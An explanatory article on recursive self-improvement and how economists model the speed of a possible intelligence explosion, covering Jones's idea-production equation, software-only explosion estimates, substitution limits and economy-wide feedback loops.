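# Recursive self-improvement and the speed of an intelligence explosion in economic models

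## What recursive self-improvement means in a growth model

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI in the research that produces better AI. An AI system might write code for its successor, choose which experiments to run, or find a training method that needs fewer chips. The successor could then do the same work better. People have argued since the 1960s about whether this loop would keep speeding up, and economists have more recently studied the question using models of economic growth. Those models already contain the same kind of loop, in which people use existing knowledge to discover new knowledge.

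The debate began with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be what he called an intelligence explosion. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

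An intelligence explosion does not "unquestionably" follow from Good's premise that a machine can design a better one, because the premise does not specify how much better the new machine is or how long the design takes. Suppose that each machine needs a year to design its successor, and that the first scores 100 on some scale of ability. If the gains are 10 points, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, every machine designs a better one, but none ever reaches 120. If each machine is instead 10% better than the last, ability grows without limit, but at a constant 10% a year. Both cases satisfy Good's premise, and neither is an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection, arguing that the explosion may not occur if ideas become harder to find or if a scarce input holds up the loop.

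Later writers tried to supply the missing step. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (quoted in Cunningham 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). This is enough for machines to eventually far exceed human ability, but with a fixed design time it yields only the steady 10% case. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky recast Good's argument as a question about growth rates: how much extra thinking do AI systems gain when they use their thinking to build better AI?

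### One phrase, several meanings

Some of the disagreement is only about what the term means. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI systems helping to train their successors, and Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, uses it to mean machine intelligence playing a growing part in its own development. Ord's definition in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is broader still and includes cases where people do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out.

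Others reserve the phrase for full automation. *When AI builds itself*, published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, uses it for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that no such system exists yet. Fortune (2026) uses a similar definition, with "little human intervention". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) used the phrase more broadly in May, when it reported that Anthropic saw signs of AI speeding up AI research and called that recursive self-improvement.

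Others use "recursive self-improvement" to mean acceleration. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert says the term requires a closed loop in which each model yields bigger improvements than the one before and friction never cancels out the gains. Lambert expects friction to prevent this, so he predicts "lossy" self-improvement.

Whether recursive self-improvement is already happening depends on the definition. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour, while people still set the priorities and judged the results. This is recursive self-improvement under Willison's definition but clearly not under Anthropic's. The figure isn't enough to decide under Lambert's, because a measure of agent effort at one date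 doesn't show whether each round of progress makes the next one larger.

The technical literature has a similar problem. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that terms such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" are used for quite different ambitions. Two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, say that they and their co-authors stopped using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term for this reason.

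The loosest sense is the safest one to keep, since it settles nothing in advance. Recursive self-improvement, then, means AI contributing to the research that makes later AI better, at any pace and with any number of people involved. Self-sustaining acceleration is a much stronger condition: the growth rate of AI progress keeps rising even though human labour and computing power stay fixed. An intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration in AI capability. (Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" more narrowly, for capability that reaches infinity at a finite date. The word for that here is singularity.)

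Full automation and high speed are both distinct from acceleration. A laboratory without people could still slow down if good ideas ran short quickly enough. According to the forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement includes a fivefold speedup between model generations, sustained for several months. Progress that jumped to five times its old rate and stayed there would be very fast but no longer accelerating.

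### The standard model of idea production

Most of the economic models start from an equation by Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford. Earlier theories of growth through research had an awkward implication, that a larger research workforce should make the economy grow permanently faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this, and proposed a modified model. In Ord's notation its central equation is

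dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how much it rises per unit of time. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues take A to be algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. They estimate that the cost of matching GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, so by that measure A rose 700-fold in seven years.

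L is research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort and the time large groups spend on coordination. Two teams that race to the same result, for example, produce only one discovery between them. With λ = 1 there is no such loss, and twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, other things equal. Doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers if λ = 0.5.

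The last factor, A^(1−β), is the effect of existing knowledge. Past discoveries give researchers better tools but leave fewer easy discoveries to make. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) describes β as the rate at which ideas get harder to find, where an "idea" is a proportional improvement in technology. If β were 0, the same team could keep adding the same percentage to technology every year. At β = 1, the team adds the same absolute amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage. Above 1, even the absolute amount shrinks.

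Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

If the number of researchers is fixed, only A changes on the right side of the equation. For any β above 0, A^(−β) falls as A rises, so growth slows. With β = 1, a team that starts at a technology level of 1 and adds one unit a year raises that level by 100% in the first year, 50% in the second, 33% in the third and 1% in the hundredth. With β = 0.5, growth slows more gradually, and its rate halves each time A quadruples. Technology keeps improving in both cases, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

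To keep the growth rate steady, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. That requires a growing research workforce, and technology then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research labour. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, or r, and is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Its value for AI is disputed. Computer chips are an example of steady growth that took increasing research effort. The number of transistors on a chip grew at a stable rate of about 35% a year for decades after 1971, but Jones calculates that by the end of that period each doubling took 18 times the research effort it had taken in the early 1970s.

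In Jones's model, the extra researchers come from population growth, so long-run economic growth depends on it. AI researchers can be added without population growth. If a rise in A lets a company run more AI researchers, or better ones, then L rises with A, and the assumption behind the slowdown no longer holds. Recursive self-improvement enters the model through this feedback from A to L. Whether the feedback overcomes β depends on how large each effect is.

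### Exponential growth, faster growth and singularities

When research labour depends on technology in this way, a simple version of the model reduces to dA/dt = k · A^p, where A is the level of technology, k is a constant, and the exponent p combines every effect of A on its own progress. If p is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If p equals 1, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. If p is above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date.

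Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever reaching a singularity, though this equation excludes that case. Ord gives the example dA/dt = A · log(A), under which the growth rate rises forever but A is finite at every date. The table compares the patterns. In each, A starts at 1 and the first doubling takes two years.

| Pattern | Length of successive doublings, in years | Year A reaches 4 | Year A reaches 16 | Year A reaches 1,024 | Year A reaches infinity |
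|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing growth (β = 1, fixed researchers) | 2, 4, 8, 16 … | 6 | 30 | 2,046 | never |
| Exponential | 2, 2, 2, 2 … | 4 | 8 | 20 | never |
| Faster than exponential, no singularity | 2, 1, ⅔, ½ … | 3 | 4.2 | 5.9 | never |
| Singularity | 2, 1, ½, ¼ … | 3 | 3.75 | 3.996 | 4 |

The bottom row is a toy model that Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In it, AI researchers make computers faster and run on the computers they improve, so each doubling of computing speed halves the time to the next. The doubling times, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, add up to 4. In the row above, the doubling times also shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their sum to be finite. An observer could hardly tell the two patterns apart during the first three doublings.

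Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. If a model has a singularity, something left out of the equation, such as a physical limit, must cause growth to depart from the model's curve before that date. Until then, the curve may still describe growth better than an exponential would.

In the sense that matters for these models, "explosive growth" is growth whose rate keeps rising. Other definitions use a fixed threshold. Cunningham's survey of definitions lists thresholds for economic growth of 20% a year (William Nordhaus) and 30% a year (Tom Davidson). An economy growing at a constant 40% a year would pass both thresholds, but its growth would still be exponential.

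### Elasticity and substitution

The arguments between economists depend mainly on two more ideas. The first is elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If a café opens for 1% longer, with the same menu and prices, and sells 0.5% more coffee, the elasticity of sales with respect to opening hours is 0.5. The exponents in Jones's equation are also elasticities, so a 1% increase in researchers raises the pace of discovery by λ%.

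To work out whether a loop sustains itself, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along each path by which A affects its own rate of progress, then add the products. Acceleration requires a total above 1. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% better algorithms raise AI capability by 0.8%, and that 1% more capability raises the pace of algorithmic discovery by 0.5%. That path contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the direct effect of existing knowledge, 1−β, is another 0.4, the total is 0.8 and growth slows. If the 0.5% were instead 0.9%, the total would be 1.12 and growth would accelerate.

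These numbers can change as AI improves, usually because of substitution. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. A taxi firm, for example, needs cars and drivers. If σ is 0, extra cars without drivers carry nobody. If σ is 0.5, spare cars help a little, since a driver whose car breaks down can take another, but the number of drivers still limits the number of trips. In the usual formula, if the two inputs are equally weighted and start out equally plentiful, even an unlimited supply of cars would at most double the number of trips. Only when σ is above 1 can enough cars make up for any shortage of drivers, as they would if the cars drove themselves.

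The same arithmetic applies to research. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary parts, where AI can improve only one and the total compute is the sum of what each part uses. If both parts use the same amount at the start, perfecting one only halves the total. The resulting acceleration is temporary unless AI learns to improve the other part too. A weak link is a necessary task that improves slowly and so limits the whole process, such as a decision only people can make.

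Different judgements about these quantities lead to four views of an intelligence explosion. The first is that better algorithms alone could set off a rapid explosion on a fixed stock of chips. The second is that an explosion could involve the wider economy, as AI raises output and the extra output pays for more chips and research. Jones, in more recent work, expects weak links to slow growth until the vast majority of them have been automated. Ord emphasizes how long a full round of improvement takes, which is at least months if each new model needs months of training.

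Whether progress accelerates, how quickly, and how far it goes are separate questions, as the bottom row of the table shows. If the first doubling took twenty years instead of two, and each later doubling still took half as long as the one before, the singularity would come in year 40 instead of year 4. If the first doubling took two years but a physical limit stopped A at 16, growth would end after four doublings, in just under four years.

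## The view that software research alone could produce a rapid explosion

People who expect a software intelligence explosion think that AI researchers would keep finding better training methods, that each one would make those researchers more productive, and that progress would therefore keep speeding up on a fixed stock of chips. A company can use a better training method immediately on every chip it owns, while getting more chips means waiting for factories to make them. "Software" here means everything about an AI system apart from its hardware: the model's design, the training method, the data, the prompts, and the "scaffolding", the surrounding program that lets a model use tools or work in several steps.

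Experiments use computing power, so researchers have more ideas than they can test, and a lab's progress depends heavily on which experiments it runs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, describes how AI researchers could learn more from the same chips. They could catch bugs and design flaws before an experiment starts, favour the most promising lines of work, compare each result with all the earlier ones, and stop an experiment once its main result is in. They could also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, as OpenAI did for some properties of GPT-4 using systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

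Suppose a lab has enough computing power to run 100 trials a month, and 5 of them lead to an improvement. An AI that predicts results better might raise that number to 10. If some of those improvements halve the computing power each trial needs, the lab can run 200 trials a month, and 20 of them succeed at the new rate. Using the same chips, the lab now finds four times as many improvements, which it applies to the AI that chooses the next trials. Some can take effect almost immediately, because a better prompt or scaffold doesn't require training a new model.

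Choosing better trials can't sustain a rapid explosion on its own. A success rate of 5% can rise at most twentyfold before every trial succeeds. After that, the lab needs trials that use fewer resources or discoveries that bring larger gains, and both get harder to find as the easy ones run out. So the argument depends on whether each round of improvement adds enough research ability to complete the next, more difficult round.

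### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky called this quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment, and illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, a neutron splits an atom, which releases more neutrons, which split more atoms. The reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. It dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes.

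The reaction grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, and it could not grow without them. If k had been 1.0006 counting only the neutrons that came out immediately, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. The speed of the reaction depended on how long each round took as well as on the return.

Yudkowsky sketched three cases for self-improving AI. In the "fizzle", returns are logarithmic, because most search problems grow exponentially harder. An AI that invests 1,000 units of thinking in itself might gain 6.908 units (the natural logarithm of 1,000). If it reinvests those too, the gain rises only to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. In the "combustion", returns are just high enough for steady exponential growth, as in the world economy. In the "explosion", returns are far higher, because AI can use its discoveries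 to enlarge, speed up and redesign itself, which people could never do to themselves.

Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence that returns don't collapse. If each gain in intelligence were exponentially harder to achieve, one would expect the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* to have taken ten times as long as the step before it, but it did not. Yudkowsky admits that this is heavily oversimplified. It also concerns natural selection rather than research, so at most it suggests that improvements to a brain don't run out quickly.

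Whether chess shows diminishing returns to computing power depends on how playing strength is measured. Exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in Elo rating, the standard measure of a player's strength, and this seems to be evidence against a rapid explosion. But Ord points out that Elo is a logarithmic scale. Each extra 100 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by the same factor, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in those odds. No natural scale for intelligence exists that would settle which measure is right, which is one reason later models mostly measure efficiency instead.

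A mathematical version of the loop existed long before Yudkowsky's essay. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, modelled AI researchers who make computers cheaper, which in turn lets people buy more AI researchers. The model has two equations:

dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = a · c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and starts at 1. x is the computing power a dollar buys, and R is yearly spending on AI researchers. The constant a is set so that the cost of computing halves every four years while c stays at 1. Once machines have doubled the community, the cost halves every two years. The same budget then buys more AI researchers, who cut the cost even faster.

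For any positive level of spending, c reaches infinity at a finite date. If one year's budget could buy the equivalent of the whole human research community at the starting price, the singularity comes after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long because most of the growth comes from the feedback loop. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but still thought a hundredfold expansion of the research community within 11 years very likely. Ord's simplified version of the model leaves out spending and reaches its singularity after 4 years.

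Solomonoff's equations have no term for ideas getting harder to find (β is 0 in Jones's notation), so a research community of fixed size could halve the cost of computing every four years forever. The history of chips contradicts this, since keeping up a steady pace took more and more research. Solomonoff went further in an afterthought, assuming that a machine n times as large would do much more than n times as much science because its parts could share ideas better than people can by talking, which amounts to a λ above 1. Later models dropped both assumptions and moved the feedback loop from hardware to software.

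### AI labour as compute times efficiency

In these later models, the amount of AI research labour depends on how many chips a company gives to research and how much work it gets from each:

L = C · A

C is computing power and A is the efficiency of the software. If the company finds a way to run its AI researchers on half the computing power, A doubles, and the same chips can run twice as many of them. Substituting C · A for L in Jones's equation gives

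dA/dt = δ · (C · A)^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A in the growth rate was −β, so progress always slowed. Now it is λ−β. Better software still makes the next idea harder to find, which lowers the exponent by β, but it also adds researchers, which raises it by λ. If λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1, the growth rate rises with every improvement even with C fixed. This equation then also produces a singularity, because the exponent on A in dA/dt is above 1.

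The derivation assumes that AI does all of the research, because L no longer includes human researchers. A must also measure how efficiently a finished model runs. Much of the available data measures how efficiently a company can train a model, and Forethought assumes that both kinds of efficiency improve at about the same pace.

Forethought explains the threshold with a toy example in which AI researchers write papers. One AI writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, two AIs need three months for the 6 papers, and four AIs need four and a half months for the 18. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. If the second doubling instead takes 3 papers and the third 4.5, the first three doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and just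 over 1 month. If that pattern continues, infinitely many doublings take 8 months in total. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if the number of papers needed more than doubles with each doubling of efficiency, and it accelerates if that number less than doubles. In terms of r, the slowing case is about 0.6 and the accelerating case about 1.7.

### Acceleration without speed

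Even if r is above 1, progress may accelerate very gradually. In this model, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table compares four cases in which the first doubling takes six months.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Fifth doubling takes | Thousandfold gain after | Singularity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 6 months | 5 years | never |
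| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 93% | 4.5 months | 3.7 years | 7.5 years |
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 89% | 3.8 months | 3.1 years | 4.6 years |
| 1 | 0.33 | 3 | 63% | 4 weeks | 16 months | 16 months |

In the second row, r is above 1 and the equation leads to a singularity, but growth would look close to exponential for the first year or two because the doubling time shrinks only from 6 months to 5.6 and then 5.2. In the bottom row, the fifth doubling takes only four weeks, and the equation reaches infinity about five days after a thousandfold gain. No real laboratory could follow the curve through those five days, but it would already have the thousandfold gain by then.

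The two middle rows have the same r, but their singularities are almost three years apart. The threshold depends only on the ratio of λ to β, while the pace of acceleration depends on the difference between them, so an estimate of r alone cannot be used to predict the date of a singularity.

The length of the first doubling matters just as much. If it is short, progress can be fast for a while even as it slows. Forethought considers a case with r at 0.7 and a first doubling of one month. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, but software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year. Forethought compares this, very roughly, with the current yearly improvement in the best AI systems from software and hardware combined. A government or a safety team could still struggle to keep up with a "fizzle" like this, which would start from AI that can already do all AI research.

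### How fast the first doublings might be

Forethought bases its estimate of the first doubling on the pace of software progress under human researchers. Between 2012 and 2023, the efficiency of training language models doubled about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a model of given ability halved about every 3.6 months from late 2021, but some of that drop came from cheaper chips and lower profit margins. Forethought uses six months, roughly midway between the two figures. The GPT-2 estimate by Cunningham and colleagues implies a slower doubling time of about nine months.

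Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running it, so when training ends, the same chips can run a great many copies. In 2025 Forethought estimated that the number of copies was probably in the hundreds of thousands and expected it to reach many millions within a few years. But if an AI needed thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thinking, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Forethought expects the computation needed to fall quickly, so that AI supplies orders of magnitude more research labour than people do. Its rough guess is that software would then double every month or two.

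That guess is hard to reconcile with the rest of the calculation. If at least a hundred times as much labour makes progress only three to six times as fast, λ can't be much above 0.4, at least for a sudden increase of that size. Yet Forethought's projections leave out the losses from duplicated work, which amounts to setting λ at 1. With r at 3 and a first doubling of one month, the singularity comes in just under three months if λ is 1, but in about six if λ is 0.39. Either would be extraordinarily fast, but with r closer to 1, the same correction could add much more time.

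Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. From the record of software progress, Forethought first estimates r at about 1 to 4, then lowers this to about 0.5 to 2 because researchers' computing power for experiments was also growing each year. Since that range falls on both sides of 1, Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives a probability of about 50% that better software alone would sustain acceleration, setting aside regulation and other human obstacles. Eth and Davidson expect the fixed stock of chips and the length of training runs to slow the feedback loop, but think AI researchers would probably find ways around both.

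The value of r cannot stay above 1 forever, because there must be a best possible use of a given set of chips, and r falls to zero as software approaches it. Eth and Davidson see no reason for that limit to lie just above the level of the first fully automated researchers. Humans are only the first species on Earth able to do science, and by common estimates a person learns to adulthood using orders of magnitude less computation than training such an AI would take. This makes a lot of room for improvement plausible, but it doesn't show how much of that improvement research could achieve or how soon r would start to fall.

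Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, ran many simulations with different values for the initial speedup, for r and for the distance to the limit. Their central value for r was 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They estimated about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. A "year of progress" means a year at the recent pace, which came partly from growing hardware, so software alone would have to match the gains from both.

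The limit is the weakest of these inputs. Davidson based it on various people's guesses about how far software could improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain, and had others review the results. In reply to a critic, Davidson accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulated range, and that a wider range would make the most dramatic explosions more likely. So the 20% depends heavily on a quantity that nobody has measured. The 60% is more reliable, because three years' worth of progress would use up much less of the possible improvement.

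### Efficiency and intelligence

Ord objects that models built on L = C · A describe an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion, rather than an intelligence explosion. In these models, A measures how many AI researchers a unit of compute can run, and nothing in the equations makes an individual researcher more intelligent. A company could go from a million AI researchers to a billion without any of them being more intelligent than the first million.

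Ord also gives the best reply, which is that the model may give a lower bound. AI researchers who can work on efficiency can also work on intelligence, and they would choose whichever helped more. If efficiency alone is enough for acceleration, the option of improving intelligence can only add to it. Forethought uses a similar idea to include intelligence in r, counting a gain in ability as a "doubling" of software if it raises the AI's total research output as much as doubling the number of copies would.

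Software research alone could produce a rapid explosion only if more copies of an AI can substitute for better ones. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that often they can't. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and therefore separates efficiency from capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. People must still do the remaining tasks, however many copies of the AI are running.

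Under Tadepalli's formula, with the paper's elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61, AI that can do half of all research tasks raises total research capacity at most about sixfold, even with unlimited efficiency. At 90% of tasks, the maximum is about 370-fold. Efficiency gains therefore stall unless capability also keeps growing. Capability gains alone stall too, because they spread the same chips over more tasks. In Tadepalli's simulations, both conditions held 49% of the time, close to Forethought's 50%.

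So the lower bound holds for a laboratory in which AI can do every task. Before that point it can fail, because the equation counts AI as doing work that it can't yet do. Even after that point, the bound applies to the amount of research, not to the resulting abilities. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check. AI might still fall short of human ability on other problems, even with unlimited efficiency.

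### Forecasts

Forecasts differ partly because some predict when full automation will arrive and others predict how fast progress will be afterwards. The takeoff forecast published with *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project released in April 2025, assumed that AI would first match the best human programmers and then reach superintelligence roughly a year later. In December 2025 the group replaced its model with one that predicted the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had, mainly because it assumed a smaller speedup from AI that does only part of the work. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has given a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without people by the end of 2028, but his estimate doesn't cover how fast progress would be after that.

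In a 2025 pilot study by METR, experts gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions, gave it an 8% chance.

Davidson and Houlden's 60% for a similar speedup is much higher than these figures because it assumes that AI has already fully automated AI research. Someone who accepted that 60% and saw a one-in-three chance of full automation in time would arrive at the experts' 20%. With Clark's 60% for automation, the same calculation gives 36%. Arriving at the superforecasters' 8% would require either a chance of automation of only about 13% or a much lower chance of the speedup after automation.

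## The view that an explosion would run through the wider economy

Models of a software intelligence explosion hold the number of chips fixed. In practice, a company that earns more from its AI can buy more chips and pay for more research, which gives it better AI to sell. The second view is that this longer loop, from AI to output to investment and back to AI, could sustain an explosion even if software research alone could not.

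Every economy already has part of this loop, since firms spend some of their income on machines that help them produce more. But an economy can't buy more people as it gets richer. If two-thirds of income goes to workers, doubling the machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by only about 26% in the standard formula, and the next doubling requires twice as many new machines. Doubling the workers as well would double output. With chips that run capable enough models, firms could buy more labor as well as more machines.

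For most of history, extra output led to extra people. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that world economic growth sped up so much over the last 10,000 years because labour, capital and technology could all accumulate. Better farming fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The link between output and population broke when richer families began to have fewer children, and income per person in the leading economies has since grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years. On this account, AI workers would restore the link between output and the size of the workforce.

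80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a simple version of the new loop. If a chip costs $2 an hour to run and does $20 worth of work in that time, its owner will buy as many more as the factories can supply. The extra chips can run more copies of the AI and also train a better one, so revenue may rise faster than computing power. The leading AI companies have been increasing their computing power by about 3 to 4 times a year and their revenue by about 4 to 5 times. At the midpoints of these ranges, 1% more computing power has come with about 1.2% more revenue. Revenue has therefore grown faster than computing power, as the loop requires, but software also improved over the same years, so it's unclear how much of the extra revenue came from the chips.

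### Machines that build machines

The most reliable part of the argument concerns production rather than research. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review the models that economists have used and begin with the extreme case in which machines can do any job that people do:

Y = A · K + B · L

Y is output, K is the stock of machines and L is the number of human workers. A is the productivity of each machine and B is the productivity of each worker. A is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If each machine adds 0.3 machines a year, after subtracting wear and tear and what people consume, the stock grows by 30% a year, and output soon grows at about the same rate. This is far faster than any modern economy grows, but it is still exponential. If technology also improves, A rises and growth accelerates, so the number of machines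 might double in one year and triple in the next.

The usual objection is that natural resources such as land are in fixed supply. Trammell and Korinek point out that resources account for less than 5% of income, and that people use energy at less than 1/5,000 of the rate at which sunlight delivers it. In their model with a fixed supply of land, long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that goes to things the economy can't accumulate. That share is about 67% today, nearly all of it labour, but full automation would leave only the 5% for resources. Technological progress of 1% a year would then support output growth of 20% a year instead of 1.5%. Land still stops growth from accelerating in this version, but only after automation has raised it more than tenfold. If resources are harder to replace than the model assumes, they will eventually hold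 growth down, though probably after a long period of acceleration.

The effects of automating research are less certain. For the economy as a whole, common estimates put the returns to research at about a third, far below the threshold of 1. With those returns and a population that grows by 1% a year, Trammell and Korinek's equations imply that automating all research, but no production, would raise the long-run rate of technological progress only from 0.33% to 0.5% a year. There could still be a large temporary boost. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers in the world. If the virtual researchers then worked out how to automate production, the boost would become permanent.

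They also describe mechanisms that could stop automated research from speeding up growth at all. Some experiments have to be done in sequence, so extra researchers may not help beyond a certain point. Companies invest in a new product because they expect to profit from it before a rival overtakes them, and if progress became too fast, they would not have time to recover the investment. Research may also need information that only economic activity generates, such as records of how people do their jobs. In that case, even a very large number of brilliant virtual researchers would eventually have to wait for the rest of the economy to grow. This last possibility would rule out a lasting software-only explosion but not the longer loop.

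Automating production as well as research makes acceleration easier than automating research alone. Suppose that AI does all research and that capital, including AI, earns a share α of income from production. Research then sustains acceleration if r/(1−α) is above 1, whereas with only research automated, r itself must be above 1. If r is a third, α would have to exceed two-thirds, about double its present level.

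### Four linked sectors

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the whole loop in the most detail. Korinek co-wrote this paper as well as the review, so it is not an independent check on the review. The model divides the economy into software research, hardware research, general research, and the production of goods and services. AI can do some share of the tasks in each. An advance in one sector gives the others more or cheaper AI workers, and these spillovers can offset diminishing returns within each sector.

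The number of AI workers depends on how efficient the software is, how much computing power a dollar buys, and how much the economy spends on chips. If spending is a fixed share of output, the AI workforce grows at the sum of the growth rates of software efficiency, hardware efficiency and output. One can test whether growth accelerates by working out how many further AI workers a 1% increase in their number eventually leads to.

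If AI does a share fS of the tasks in software research, 1% more AI workers amount to fS% more research labour. After diminishing returns, this makes software rS · fS% more efficient, where rS measures the returns to software research. Hardware works the same way and adds rH · fH%. In production, 1% more AI workers raise output by fY% once the economy has built the offices and equipment to go with them.

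General research has an extra factor. An advance that raises output by 1% also lets the economy save more and build 1% more ordinary capital, which raises output by another α%, where α is the share of income that goes to capital. That pays for still more capital, and the series 1 + α + α² and so on adds up to 1/(1−α). With α at 0.4, for example, general technology counts for 1.67 times its direct effect. Growth is explosive if the sum of all four routes is above 1:

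fY + fS · rS + fH · rH + fA · rA/(1−α) > 1

This is the counterpart of Yudkowsky's k for the whole economy, except that below 1 growth settles at a steady rate instead of dying out. Davidson and colleagues estimate the returns from past research, which gives approximately

fY + 1 · fS + 5 · fH + 0.53 · fA

Hardware has by far the largest weight because chip efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the research workforce behind it. The table applies these weights to different patterns of automation.

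| Software research | Hardware research | General research | Production | Sum | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% | 0.60 | steady |
| 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 1.05 | explosive |
| 0 | 21% | 0 | 0 | 1.05 | explosive |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0.53 | steady |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | on the threshold |
| 100% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 1.33 | explosive |

If AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, the threshold for an explosion is 1/7.53, or about 13%. If AI automates only hardware research, the threshold is 20%. Software research has a weight of 1, so automating all of it only just reaches the threshold, and a small amount of automation anywhere else would then cross it. The longer loop through the wider economy therefore matters even if AI transforms software research first.

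*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, gives automating a hardware research task about ten times the weight of automating a production task. The weights above give a ratio of five, and ten is closer to their ratio between hardware research and general research. The column also reports that, in economies below the threshold, automating 8% of tasks everywhere is enough to double long-run growth, so most of the effect comes late. With a sum of 0.5, each initial increase in AI workers eventually doubles, since 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 2, and with a sum of 0.9 it grows tenfold.

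The conclusions are sensitive to different weights. If rH were 1 instead of 5, the threshold for equal automation would rise from 13% to 28%. The figure of 5 may well be too high, because it credits chip researchers with everything that made chips better, and Trammell and Korinek note that it holds only if the industry gained nothing from advances elsewhere. Halving rS raises the 13% threshold only to 14%, but it lowers the sum in the table's bottom row to 0.83, so full automation of software research with 5% automation elsewhere no longer leads to an explosion. An explosion in that case requires rS above about 0.67, and Forethought's range for rS is 0.5 to 2.

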